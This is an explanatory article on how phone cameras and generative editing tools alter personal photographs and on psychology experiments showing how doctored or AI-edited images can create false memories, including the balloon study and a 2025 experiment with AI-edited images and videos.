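# Generative editing of personal photographs and the reliability of memory and evidence

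## How memory uses photographs and how a phone makes them

Generative photo editing is the use of an artificial intelligence model to change what a photograph shows. The model can remove a stranger or open closed eyes, and it creates the new part of the picture using patterns it learned from a large stock of other pictures. The result can look like a photograph of something no camera recorded. People have long altered photographs, but until recently this took a professional or a patient amateur with software such as Photoshop. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Magic Eraser, Apple's editing functions and Adobe's generative fill among the tools that have made it routine for people to alter their own pictures. Phone makers also run related models inside the camera, which act on a photograph before its owner sees it.

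People keep personal photographs partly to help them remember and partly to show what happened. For both purposes, they assume that the picture shows what was in front of the lens. How much harm a false detail can do depends on how people remember and on which of several quite different kinds of processing produced it.

### How recall works

Psychologists think remembering a day at a lake is more like rebuilding it than playing back a recording, though it can feel like playback. *State-Dependent Memory* credits the early experimenter Frederick Bartlett, who studied memory for drawings and stories, with showing that people keep fragments of what they encounter and unknowingly fill in the rest from general knowledge. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, people store the features of an event separately and recombine them when they recall it. *Episodic representation*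 describes recall as constructing a model of the event around what a person knows about such occasions. People rely heavily on this general knowledge because much of the specific information fades.

A retrieval cue starts the process, and it can be anything in a person's surroundings or thoughts that helps bring an event back. A photograph is an unusually rich cue because it supplies the faces, the place and the light all at once. As *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* points out, the same constructive ability lets people imagine next year's holiday as well as recall last year's, so it would be wrong to treat it as a fault. But the rebuilt event can contain parts from somewhere else.

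The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information that a person encounters after an event becomes part of their memory of it. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* describes the three stages psychologists usually use to study it. People witness an event, encounter false information about some of its details, and then try to recall the original event. The false information may come from a leading question, a friend's mistaken account, or a picture.

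Whether it does damage depends largely on source monitoring, the judgement of where a remembered detail came from. People have to work out the origin because it does not come to mind with the detail. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* describes how they can tie a memory to the wrong moment, place or person, or mistake something they only imagined for something they experienced.

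Suppose a family spends a grey afternoon at a lake. That evening the father asks his phone to make the sky blue in a photo, and it also adds sunlight to the water. His eight-year-old daughter sees the edited picture on the kitchen wall for the next ten years. When a friend later asks her about that day, she recalls the cold water, a wet dog, her cousin's joke and a bright blue sky. She sincerely remembers the sky because she has seen it hundreds of times in the picture, but she mistakenly believes she saw it at the lake.

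An unedited photograph can produce the same confusion. She might also "remember" a red boat that she never noticed at the time and knows only from the picture. She would be wrong about the source of the memory, but her belief about the day would be true because the boat was there. With the edited sky, the same ordinary mistake produces a false memory, which *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) defines as a recollection of something that did not occur or that differs from what did. The paper also describes a more serious hypothetical case, in which an automatic filter removes bystanders from a photograph that turns out to matter to a criminal investigation, and the photographer comes to remember the scene as the picture shows it.

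Remembering also differs from believing. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* defines belief as trusting that an event occurred and recollection as re-experiencing it, with vivid images. People believe that they were born, for example, but nobody recollects it. Someone can also recollect an event that they no longer believe happened. *Unringing the bell* recounts that the psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper, and that the image stayed with him after he learned as an adult that she had made the story up. People appear to give up beliefs more easily than recollections when others contradict them, according to *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*. So if the father owns up, his daughter may stop believing that the sky was blue but still picture it that way.

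People say "I remember" when they mean only that they are sure something happened, and *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* warns that an observer can then count a belief as a memory. That caution applies to every figure for how many people "remembered" an invented event, including figures from the well-known experiment with a faked balloon ride.

### From sensor to photograph

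Software had already processed the picture on the kitchen wall extensively before the father edited it. A phone's small lens and sensor gather little light, so any single exposure is noisy, with random speckle that is worst in the shadows. Phone makers compensate with computational photography, which uses software to make a picture from one or more sensor readings instead of recording a single exposure. Hasinoff (2018) wrote in *Introducing the HDR+ Burst Photography Dataset* that every photograph Google's system takes "is actually a composite" of a short burst of exposures.

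According to the survey *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a phone usually records frames continuously into a small buffer while the camera app is open, overwriting the oldest. When the owner presses the shutter, the software takes the frames from around that moment. Google's HDR+ merges two to eight of them, each deliberately underexposed. A draft MIT textbook chapter, *Application to cell phones*, explains that detail in a bright window is permanently lost once the sensor saturates, whereas a dark corner is only noisy, and averaging frames reduces noise. Google later began merging frames with different exposure times to get cleaner shadows, as Ernst and Wronski describe in *HDR+ with Bracketing on Pixel Phones* (2021). Night modes collect their frames after the shutter press, exposing some for more than 300 milliseconds each when little in the scene is moving.

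The software then aligns the frames, because the hand has shaken and the dog has moved between them. It chooses one frame taken close to the shutter press as the base, cuts the others into tiles, and searches for the shift that lines each tile up with the base.

Then it merges them. In outline, the brightness at each point is a weighted average over the aligned frames,

$$\hat{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

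where $I_i$ is the reading from frame $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A reading gets a high weight if it is reliable and agrees with the base frame, and a weight near zero if it disagrees. On the still parts of the scene the noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so four frames halve it. On the moving dog the software falls back on the base frame and accepts more noise. Where alignment fails and the weights do not catch the failure, the dog gets a ghostly double edge.

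Each point on the sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. The software estimates the other two from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. Two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates, which *Mobile Computational Photography* suggests may shock "the naive consumer". The software also corrects for the tint of the light.

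The software then reduces noise, typically by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of similar pixels, nearby or elsewhere in the frame. Too much noise reduction smears fine textures such as grass. Next, tone mapping compresses the sensor's range of brightness, between 1,024 and 16,384 levels, into the 256 or 1,024 levels of the finished file. The software can apply a single curve to the whole picture or adjust areas separately, for example by brightening a face and darkening the sky. Makers also tune colours to please, and may tune the same camera to look more vivid in some regional markets than in others. A grey afternoon can therefore look more cheerful than it was, even if no object in the picture is false.

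Sharpening is the last big step. The classic method exaggerates differences already in the picture. It blurs a copy, subtracts that copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds some of the detail back. Learned sharpening instead uses a neural network trained on pairs of poor and good pictures to turn a poor picture into a good one. Many different sharp scenes could have produced the same blurred picture, and the network produces only one version, which may not match the scene that was photographed.

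The detail a neural network adds to a photograph depends on how its makers trained it. Training that penalises every wrong pixel leads the network to average the possibilities, which gives a soft image, while training that rewards pictures that look real gives a crisp image that may be wrong. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, show a number plate on which an R has become an A and an M has become an N, a face whose gaze and teeth have shifted, and a QR code that no longer scans. They regard most invented detail in today's cameras as benign, such as crisper edges and textures, and see the risk mainly in high digital zoom and very dark scenes. They also find that the early processing steps, which recover the signal, seldom invent anything, while the enhancement at the end often can.

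That order may not last. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) describes a single network that does nearly everything from noise removal to sharpening in one pass. *DarkDiff* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project of Purdue University and Apple, adapts an existing image generator to process photographs taken in near darkness. Both are research systems, but they address the camera's own processing.

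### How a generative model fills a gap

Suppose the father also wants to remove a passing stranger from the lake picture. He circles the stranger, and the circled region becomes what engineers call a mask. The textbook chapter *Inpainting, texture synthesis* notes that erasing the stranger leaves a hole about which the photograph contains no information. The camera recorded him and not the shore behind him, so whatever fills the hole comes from an assumption about what such pictures look like.

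Older software filled gaps in a photograph by continuing the surrounding lines and colours inward, which works for a scratch, or by copying patches, such as grass, from elsewhere in the same photograph. A system from 2007 searched millions of other photographs for a piece that would fit. A generative model is trained on millions of pictures and produces a new piece.

Many of these models work by diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to pictures a little at a time until only static is left, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then start from fresh static and work back to a picture. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed how to make such a model fill a hole. The process begins with static. At each step the network removes a little noise, and the software then overwrites everything outside the hole with the real photograph, to which it has added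 just as much noise as belongs to that step:

$$\text{next image} = m\,P + (1-m)\,G$$

Here $P$ is the photograph with its added noise, $G$ is the network's latest version of the picture, and $m$ is 1 where the camera's pixels stay and 0 inside the hole. The software computes this sum separately for each pixel. Because the real surroundings are included at every step, the invented part comes to fit them. With only one pass through the steps, the fit is superficial. In a picture of a dog, for example, the hole was filled with fur that matched the coat but made no anatomical sense. Lugmayr and colleagues fixed this by repeatedly adding noise back and redoing the steps, which gave the software more chances to make the two parts consistent. Newer systems, such as the one in *StyleText* (2026), apply a similar method to a compressed version of the image and let the user type a description of what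 should appear.

Different static gives a different fill, which is convenient for a designer. But there was only one stretch of shore behind the stranger, and the model can generate as many versions of it as the father requests, so a fill is not reliable evidence of what was there.

Editors that take a typed instruction and no mask tend to regenerate the whole picture, so they can also change things the user didn't ask them to change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one such model beautifying the sitter while adding an object to a portrait, and moving an elephant while removing something from another picture. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these unrequested changes accumulate when each edit starts from the previous edited version. Pasting only the edited region back into the original leaves every other pixel unchanged, but the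 owner could not easily tell from the finished picture whether an app had done this.

### Selecting, estimating and inventing

Each of these operations does one of three things with the camera's readings. One is selecting, which means choosing among pixels that the sensor recorded. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a feature that searches up to 150 frames of a group for one in which everybody looks right, and blends several if it finds none. If a blend only takes each face from its best frame, the sensor recorded every face, but the people may never have all smiled at the same moment.

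Estimating means calculating a value from measurements that bear on it, as merging and demosaicing do. The tremor of a hand shifts each frame of a burst by a fraction of a pixel, so the frames sample the scene at slightly different points, and merging them can yield real detail that no single frame holds. Google's phones use this method for zoom up to 30 times. Beyond that, according to Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the Pixel 11 Pro rebuilds the distant image with generative AI and "new, detail-rich pixels". This is inventing, which means making content that the measurements do not determine. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the earlier version extrapolates details the sensor "couldn't physically capture". Android Authority reported that Google has said it does not apply that model to people.

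The line between estimating and inventing is not sharp, and a feature such as Samsung's treatment of the Moon can be hard to classify. A useful test is whether the picture would have changed if the scene had been slightly different. The merged frames would show a green coat if the daughter had worn one, so they are an estimate of what was there. The fill that replaced the stranger was invented, because it would have been the same grass even if there had been a bench behind the stranger.

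Software can select, estimate or invent either at capture or later. When a photograph is edited later, somebody asked for the change, knew of it at least that day, and may still have the original. Capture-time processing finishes before the user first sees the photograph, so nobody has a reason to suspect a change, and there is usually no earlier version to compare. Masud and colleagues propose storing 180 kilobytes of extra data in each file so that the owner could closely reconstruct the picture from before the camera's AI enhanced it.

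### Trace and report

Wu and colleagues describe photographs as a "prosthetic memory" that people value for its "indexical relationship to reality". An index, in this sense, is a sign made by the thing it represents, such as a footprint. When someone photographs a red boat on a lake, light from the scene passes through the lens and sets the readings on the sensor. If the boat had been ten metres to the left, it would be further left in the picture, whatever the photographer believed or wanted.

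A witness's report depends on what the witness noticed, remembered and chose to say, so if the witness overlooked a boat, the report leaves it out. A photograph can show things its maker never noticed, which is why it can settle a family argument and why newsrooms and courts have given it more weight than a sketch. Photographers could always mislead by framing, staging or retouching, but a staged photograph still records the staged scene, and retouching took more work than most people would put into a snapshot.

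Selected and estimated pixels still depend on the scene, though sometimes only loosely. An invented region depends on the training pictures and the request, and on the scene only at the edges, where it had to match. The textbook chapter states that "An inpainted region is not evidence", because the region looks like a record of the scene but shows something the camera did not record.

The loss matters especially for memory because people use photographs to check what they remember, and the check is useful only if the picture is independent of the memory. If the daughter ever doubts that the sky was blue, she will probably look at the photograph on the kitchen wall, which may be where her memory of a blue sky came from.

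## Doctored photographs of a balloon ride and false childhood memories

Years before phones could fake a photograph, psychologists showed that a faked photograph could give someone a false memory. They had already done this with stories in the 1990s. Researchers gave volunteers short accounts of several childhood events, one of them invented, said that all the accounts came from a relative, and asked the volunteers to try to remember each event. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell used a story about getting lost in a shopping mall, and a quarter of their volunteers came to report memories of it. Researchers call this method memory implantation. Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002), in *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, replaced the story with a faked photograph.

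### The balloon experiment

Twenty people in New Zealand secretly helped the researchers by each recruiting a relative, a student aged 18 to 28, who had never been up in a hot air balloon. Each helper supplied snapshots from when the recruit was between four and eight years old. The researchers picked three that showed real events, such as a birthday party or a family holiday. They made a fourth picture in Photoshop by cutting the child and at least one family member out of other snapshots and pasting them into a photograph of a balloon. They printed all four in black and white at the same size. A balloon ride suited the study because any New Zealand child might have taken one, but it was unusual enough for a family to know whether it had happened.

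Each recruit had three interviews over one to two weeks. Kimberley Wade, who conducted them all, said the study was about how people reminisce. She showed the pictures one at a time and asked for everything the person could recall. When someone had no memory of the balloon ride, she told them that many people can't recall childhood events at first, and gave them a few minutes to concentrate. If that failed, she used guided imagery, asking them to close their eyes, picture themselves back in the balloon, and think about who was with them, what the weather was like and what they saw over the side of the basket. The recruits took copies of the pictures home, with instructions to spend a few minutes each night trying to remember.

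Five raters then sorted the reports into four groups. A report counted as a clear memory if the person claimed to remember the ride and consistently added details that the photograph did not show. It counted as a partial memory if the person consistently added details, such as who was there or how it felt, but did not claim to remember the ride itself. People who described images but did not present them as memories counted as "trying to recall", and the rest had no memory. When the raters disagreed, the researchers used the most cautious category.

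Nobody remembered the ride on first seeing the picture. By the end of the first interview, one person had a clear memory of it and six had partial memories. By the end of the third, four had clear memories and six had partial ones, which together make up the 50% that people usually quote. One participant began with "no memory whatsoever", but by the last interview thought the ride had cost about $10 and gone up some 20 metres, and was "pretty certain" that their mother had been on the ground taking a photo. That last detail would explain the picture, which the researchers had made on a computer.

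The partial cases are much weaker. One of these recruits had a sense of having been in the balloon but also said "my mind's playing tricks on me". When recruits rated their confidence that the ride had really happened, those with clear memories averaged 67%. Those with partial memories averaged only 25%, barely more than the 20% among people still trying to recall, so a typical person in this group thought the ride probably hadn't happened. Counting only the clear cases lowers the result to four people, or 20%. With so small a sample, the true rate for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

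The experiment had no comparison group that went through the interviews without the photograph, so it could not show how much the picture contributed. At the first interview, recruits often remarked that since there was a photograph, the ride must have happened. But on average, fewer than 30% of the statements in their reports contained anything visible in the picture. Wade and colleagues concluded that most of the detail came from the guided imagery, the recruits' own imagination and real events in their lives. The fake photograph seems mainly to have convinced the recruits that the ride had happened, and they then filled in the details.

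### Photographs compared with stories

In 2005, Garry and Wade showed some of 44 people a doctored picture of themselves in the balloon and gave the others a 45-word description of the ride. The readers learned little more than that they had gone up with a relative and had stayed low because ropes still held the balloon. *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, by Wade, Garry and colleagues, reports that the description produced more false images and memories than the photograph did. This is the opposite of what would be expected if a photograph's authority were what mattered. Garry and Wade suggested that a description gives the imagination "free rein". A photograph fixes what the balloon looked like and who was in the basket, but a reader can imagine familiar details, which make the scene feel more like a memory.

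The anchoring paper describes a further experiment, in which 53 people received both the description and the photograph but in different orders. Starting with the description might produce more false memories, because people tend to give most weight to the first evidence they receive. Or it might produce fewer, because someone who has already imagined a small round basket may become suspicious on seeing a photograph of a long one.

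Three interviews over a week supported the first prediction. People who read the description first were more likely to end up with false images or memories than those who saw the photograph first, and judges rated their belief in the ride higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Of the 27 people who read the description first, 13 mentioned a difference between the balloon in their mind and the one in the photograph, but six of those 13 still reported memories of the ride. One person had remembered the flame as very close, saw little fire in the photograph, and concluded only that they "might be imagining it".

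However, descriptions may not reliably produce more false reports than photographs. They did not at the first interview, when each group had seen only one kind of evidence, so the experiment failed to repeat the 2005 result. Wade and colleagues point out that the earlier descriptions had named the person's home town, and that such personal details can encourage false memories. The judges who scored the interviews also knew which group each person was in, because people kept mentioning the photograph or the description.

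A genuine photograph can also support a false memory if it comes with a false story. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004) told 45 undergraduates about three events from their schooldays. Two were real, and the third was an invented prank from their first or second year at school. In the story, the student and a friend slid Slime, a brightly coloured jelly toy, into the teacher's desk. The story named the real teacher, and the students' parents had confirmed that nothing like it had happened. About half of the students also received their real class photograph from that year, which showed their classmates but nothing related to the prank.

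A week later, after two interviews, a telephone call and daily attempts to remember, 65% of the students with the class photograph reported memories of the prank, compared with 23% of those without it. Those figures exclude students who described images but did not seem to be remembering. Students with false memories gave them about the same ratings for vividness and confidence as their memories of real events. When the researchers revealed that one of the three events was invented, all but three students picked the right one, probably because it was the one they had needed to work to remember. Many were still astonished when the researchers confirmed it, and one protested, "No way! I remember it!"

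Lindsay and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The photograph may have made the story seem more authoritative. It may have helped the students speculate about details, such as which classmate had been the accomplice. Or the students may have combined real faces from the picture with an imagined scene and mistaken the result for a memory, a failure of source monitoring. Extra effort is an unlikely explanation, because the students with photographs did not report practising more often than the others. The class photograph was unaltered and the accompanying story was false, so guaranteeing that photographs are unaltered would not be enough to prevent false memories.

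*When Photographs Create False Memories*, a review by Garry and Gerrie, concludes that photographs sometimes increase false memories and sometimes decrease them. The largest body of data, in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016), is consistent with this. It covers the final interview transcripts of 423 people, all scored by one method. Among people who had seen a doctored photograph of the event, 26% had a false memory, compared with 34% of those who had not. That gap is small and could be due to other differences between the studies, and every doctored photograph showed a balloon ride. Still, these data show no sign that a faked picture is an especially powerful way to implant a childhood memory. Guided imagination made a bigger difference, with a false memory rate of 37% in the conditions that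 used it and 19% in those that did not.

Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues in Scandinavia have since repeated the original balloon study with newly doctored childhood photographs. *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events* reports that nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event, close to the original 50%. The basic effect is therefore not specific to the original laboratory or its sample of 20 New Zealand students.

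### Recent actions and public events

False childhood memories are easier to create because people remember so little of that time. In 2009, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade tested whether doctored video could mislead adults about something they had done recently. Volunteers played a computer gambling game in which they took money from a bank after a right answer and returned money after a wrong one. The researchers filmed them and edited the footage so that a volunteer appeared to take money after a wrong answer. They then accused the volunteers of cheating and asked them to sign a confession. People who saw the false video confessed with less resistance than people who were only told that a video existed, and more of them came to believe that they had cheated.

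This comparison isolates the effect of seeing the evidence better than the balloon experiment did, because everyone faced the same accusation. It also concerns an event that the volunteers had every chance to remember correctly. They had played the game and handled the money, and the researchers changed only the on-screen signal that determined whether the action was legitimate. This small change resembles a phone edit more closely than the balloon picture does.

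In 2007 Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed 299 Italians photographs of two well-known protests. Some participants saw altered versions. The researchers had added a large crowd to the picture of a lone man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and riot police and a masked demonstrator to a picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003. People who saw the altered pictures estimated that the crowd in Beijing was larger and recalled more violence in Rome. They were also less inclined to join a future protest. This is good evidence that a doctored photograph can change what people say about an event and what they intend to do. It is weaker evidence about memory, because someone who remembers little about a march can work out an answer from the picture.

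Steven Frenda and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in 2013, with 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate*. Each reader saw three real political events and one of five invented ones, all with photographs. One fake showed Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran. About half said they remembered that the invented event had happened, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. Political conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember the handshake, while liberals were more likely to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina. Readers apparently accepted a fake more easily when it fit what they already thought of the politician.

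These readers had no interviews or guided imagery, so a single viewing was enough to produce a false report. It is harder to say whether it produced a false memory. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews describe a Dutch study in which two-thirds of the participants appeared to say they remembered film of the murder of the politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such film exists. When the researchers questioned them more closely, 80% of those answers turned out to mean that the participants believed they had seen the film but did not recall it. Some of the *Slate* readers may also have been reporting a belief rather than a memory.

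### How often people form false memories

Brewin and Andrews applied the same doubt to the whole literature on implantation. They defined a full false memory as one in which a person both has the experience of recollecting the event and is confident that the recollection is true. They estimated that 47% of participants in implantation studies had some recollective experience of the invented event, but only 15% had full memories. They believed textbooks and expert witnesses had made people sound far more suggestible than the data justified.

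Their criticism has support from some of the researchers they were criticising. In the Slime experiment, Lindsay and colleagues compared students' ratings of their own experiences. Students who described images without claiming to remember gave ratings much closer to those of students with no images than to those of students with false memories. Many were guessing aloud about what they "probably would have" done. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that such cases should not count as false memories. Counting them would have raised the false-memory rate from 65% to 78% with the photograph and from 23% to 45% without it.

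Earlier researchers had defined false memories differently, some requiring only that a person said "I remember" and others requiring new details. The pooled re-analysis was partly an attempt to settle the matter. Scoboria and colleagues asked trained raters to judge how far each person accepted the event, how much mental imagery they described and how much they added to what they had heard. The 423 reports fell into six groups.

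| Group | What the person's report contained | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Robust memory | High acceptance of the event, with at least moderate imagery and added detail | 11.1% |
| Full memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and added detail | 10.8% |
| Partial memory | Moderate acceptance, with some imagery and added detail | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance that the event happened, but no memory | 23.0% |
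| Rejected | A vivid description from someone who denied remembering the event | 10.4% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance or memory | 36.2% |

The first three groups add up to the paper's main figure of about 30%, twice Brewin and Andrews's estimate. Without the partial memories, the figure is 22%. The partial group is the doubtful one here too, since only 36% of its members said outright that they remembered the event, compared with 91% in the two groups above it.

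Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied to Brewin and Andrews that the true figure was higher than 15%, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. They objected most strongly to treating any such number as an upper limit, because false memories become more common and richer with each interview. Brewin and Andrews answered in *False Memories and Free Speech* that the re-analysis supported them. They cited its early results, which put 11% of people in the strictest category and 9% in the next. They thought this strikingly close to their own figure, given how differently the two teams had worked.

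The two sides' numbers are closer than their language suggests. Most of the gap between 15% and 50% comes from whether researchers count people who are unsure, and it seems right to leave them out of a claim about memory. Nash and colleagues have the better argument about an upper limit, because the average mixes strong procedures with weak ones, including some conditions that researchers designed to produce few false memories. In the pooled data, the rate was 46% among people who received a story with personal details, practised imagining it and saw no photograph of the event. However, publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, may inflate the averages. There is probably no single rate, since the result depends on the procedure and on how researchers count people who are unsure.

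The argument about memory can also distract from belief, which may matter more in practice. In two of the eight studies, 116 participants in total rated how strongly they believed the invented event had happened. Half gave ratings above the midpoint of the scale, and 28% chose the top rating. Their average belief was about the same whether or not they had developed a memory. Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that once people believe a past event happened, also remembering it makes no further difference to their behavior. Someone who is certain that their father took them up in a balloon, but can't picture it, may tell their children the story as readily as someone who can.

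The dispute has continued over the shopping mall study, which researchers repeated in 2023 with 123 participants, about five times as many as in the original. They judged that 35% had a false memory of getting lost. Mock jurors who assessed the participants' accounts were also very likely to believe that the event had happened and that the participant truly remembered it. The study used no doctored photographs, but it tested the same basic method.

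Brewin and Andrews then re-examined the data and, according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, found that no participant had formed a fully false memory. Some had expressed serious doubts about the invented details, and others had described real events. That people may have been recalling something real is a serious objection to the mall study, because many children get lost in shops and a parent may never hear of it or may forget. The objection is weaker for the balloon experiment, because a small child could hardly take a balloon ride without an adult's permission and the relatives said there had been no ride, although they could only vouch for what they knew.

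Opinion outside the laboratories has shifted somewhat towards the sceptics. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), written for general readers, says that completely false memories are not easy to implant and that psychologists should be very cautious in presenting these findings. "Not easy" is a fair description of the effort the experiments take, but even by the strictest count in the pooled data, about one person in nine formed a robust memory of an event that, as far as their family knew, had never happened.

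### What ordinary phone use lacks

All the childhood experiments rely on deception by people the participant has good reason to trust. The false material appears to come from a parent or sibling, and a university researcher vouches for it. In ordinary use, the person who edits a picture is often the one who later tries to remember the day, and at first they know exactly what they changed. The experiments are closer to the case of a relative who receives the edited picture and has no reason to doubt it, or someone whose phone altered the picture before anyone saw it, though even in these cases nobody insists that the changed detail is true.

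The experiments also involve repeated efforts to make people remember. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review for expert witnesses, describes an early study in which 51 students heard invented stories about their childhoods, such as one about spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. None of them recalled the false event at the first interview, but 18% did at the second and 25% at the third. In the experiment that varied the order of description and photograph, nobody reported anything false until the interviewer had led them through guided imagery, which involved closing their eyes and imagining details such as the weather. People scrolling through their own pictures don't do this. But they may look at the same photograph for 20 years and tell stories about it at family gatherings, while none of these experiments lasted much longer than two weeks.

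Finally, the childhood experiments used entirely invented events. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that people rarely see doctored photographs of themselves doing things they never did. Someone who removes a stranger from a lake picture or brightens the sky was usually at the lake and already believes the visit happened, so they do not have to overcome the doubt that stopped more than a third of the people in the pooled data from accepting the story. A false detail may therefore be easier to accept than a false balloon ride, but the error is usually much smaller. For both reasons, neither the 15% nor the 50% is a usable estimate of how often edited phone pictures change what people remember.

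## The 2025 experiment with AI-edited images and videos

In April 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues presented an experiment at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The team was led from the MIT Media Lab and included Elizabeth Loftus of the shopping mall study. The experiment concerned altered details in pictures rather than wholly invented events. Participants looked at some pictures, saw a second version of them a few minutes later, and answered questions about the first. Nobody interviewed them repeatedly or coaxed them to imagine anything. According to the paper's abstract, the most heavily altered material produced 2.05 times as many false memories as unedited pictures.

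### Two viewings and a game of Pac-Man

The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States, aged 20 to 73, through an online panel. They told participants they would see images, then "filtered" versions, and give feedback on the filter. The first set contained 24 images, such as a wedding, views from a trip, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. Participants had two minutes to swipe through them, which allowed five seconds per image, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

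The second viewing differed between four groups of about 50 people. One group saw the same images again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had changed 12 of the 24 images with Photoshop's AI tools. A third saw five-second videos made from the unedited images with Luma's Dream Machine, a video generator, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set. The edits included changing a runner's ethnicity, adding a military vehicle, removing melting ice and altering the time of day. Every group saw a label describing the pictures as enhanced, even the group whose pictures had not changed.

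The participants then answered 24 questions about the originals. Each question came with a copy of the picture with the important part masked. One question was whether they remembered the bride smiling in the original. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

Twelve of the pictures stayed unedited in every group, and the groups made about the same number of errors on them. This makes it unlikely that the people who saw edited pictures were less attentive or more forgetful than the rest.

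### About two more errors in twelve

The main results concern the other 12 pictures.

| What the group saw second | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Unsure | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.27 | 7.94 | 1.80 | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited images | 2.84 | 6.98 | 2.18 | 4.38 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 | 1.76 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 | 2.10 | 5.41 |

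People who saw videos of edited images made 4.64 errors in 12 answers, compared with 2.27 for people who saw the unedited images twice. That is about 2.4 more errors, or roughly twice as many (the abstract gives 2.05 times). Edited still images, which are closer to what most phone owners make, added 1.5 errors. The error rate was 19% with unedited images, 31% with edited ones and 39% with videos of edited ones. Doubling sounds more dramatic than 2.4 extra errors because the starting figure is low. But people got almost a fifth of the answers wrong even after seeing the unedited images twice, so about half of the errors in the video group are of a kind that people make without being misled.

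The effect is still large by the standards of psychology. Edited stills moved the average by about 0.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much individuals in a group differ from one another). The "unsure" column hardly changes, so the extra errors almost entirely replaced correct answers. People who saw videos of edited images were wrong nearly as often as they were right.

The comparison probably makes the edits look more damaging than they were, because the group with unedited images saw the true details a second time, which would have refreshed their memory. The two groups shown edited images, or videos of them, saw those details only once. No group saw the originals once and nothing afterwards, so the experiment can't separate how much the edited images harmed memory from how much seeing the originals again helped it. This hardly matters to a family deciding which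 version to hang on the wall, because hanging the edited picture means going without the reminder that the original would have given.

Confidence rose too, but by less. People who saw videos of edited images rated their confidence in their wrong answers 0.9 of a point higher than the unedited group did, which is the "1.19x" in the abstract. The rise for edited stills was half a point, which could be due to chance. The team also calculated a combined score by subtracting each person's total confidence in their wrong answers from their total confidence in their correct ones. The average was 32 for unedited images, 16 for edited images and 3 for videos of edited images.

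### Changes to people, objects and surroundings

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also sorted the edits by what they changed. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong.

| What the edit changed | Unedited images | Edited images | Videos of edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Environment | 9.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that the environment, such as the background, light and weather, is especially vulnerable because errors about it grew most relative to their starting rate. The paper's text puts the growth at 2.2 times, but its percentages give 3.5. Either ratio is high partly because people initially made so few errors about the environment. Changes to people increased errors the most in percentage points. Among participants who saw still images, these changes added 23 points, compared with 15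 for changes to the environment and 5 for changes to objects. The paper's suggestion that details of people are less open to further distortion therefore depends on using ratios.

Neither ranking deserves much weight, because the paper lists only three edits of each kind and a single unusual picture could change a category's result. The team presented the breakdown as exploratory. The broader pattern is more consistent, with errors increasing for everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary pictures, although each of those groups also contained only four edited images.

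Younger participants made slightly more errors. In the team's model, each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer errors, so a 60-year-old would make about one fewer than a 30-year-old. This could be due to chance, because the model tested eight factors, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about an 8% probability of at least one looking this strong. Familiarity with AI filters, education and distrust of the media made no clear difference, but a sample of 200 people is too small to rule out modest effects.

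### Errors that may not be false memories

People may give the same wrong answer on the questionnaire, that the bride was smiling in the first picture, for different reasons. They may have a mental image of her smile and sincerely believe it comes from that picture, which would be a failure of source monitoring and a false memory in the full sense. They may also remember only the later picture of the bride and reason that the first probably looked much the same, or they may be guessing.

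The confidence ratings are weaker evidence of false memory than they seem. An average of 5.4 out of 7 suggests that people were not guessing blindly, but the group that saw only unedited images had an average confidence of 4.5 in its errors, which is also above the middle of the scale. Brewin and Andrews also required the experience of recollecting for a full false memory, and participants in this experiment never described what, if anything, came to mind.

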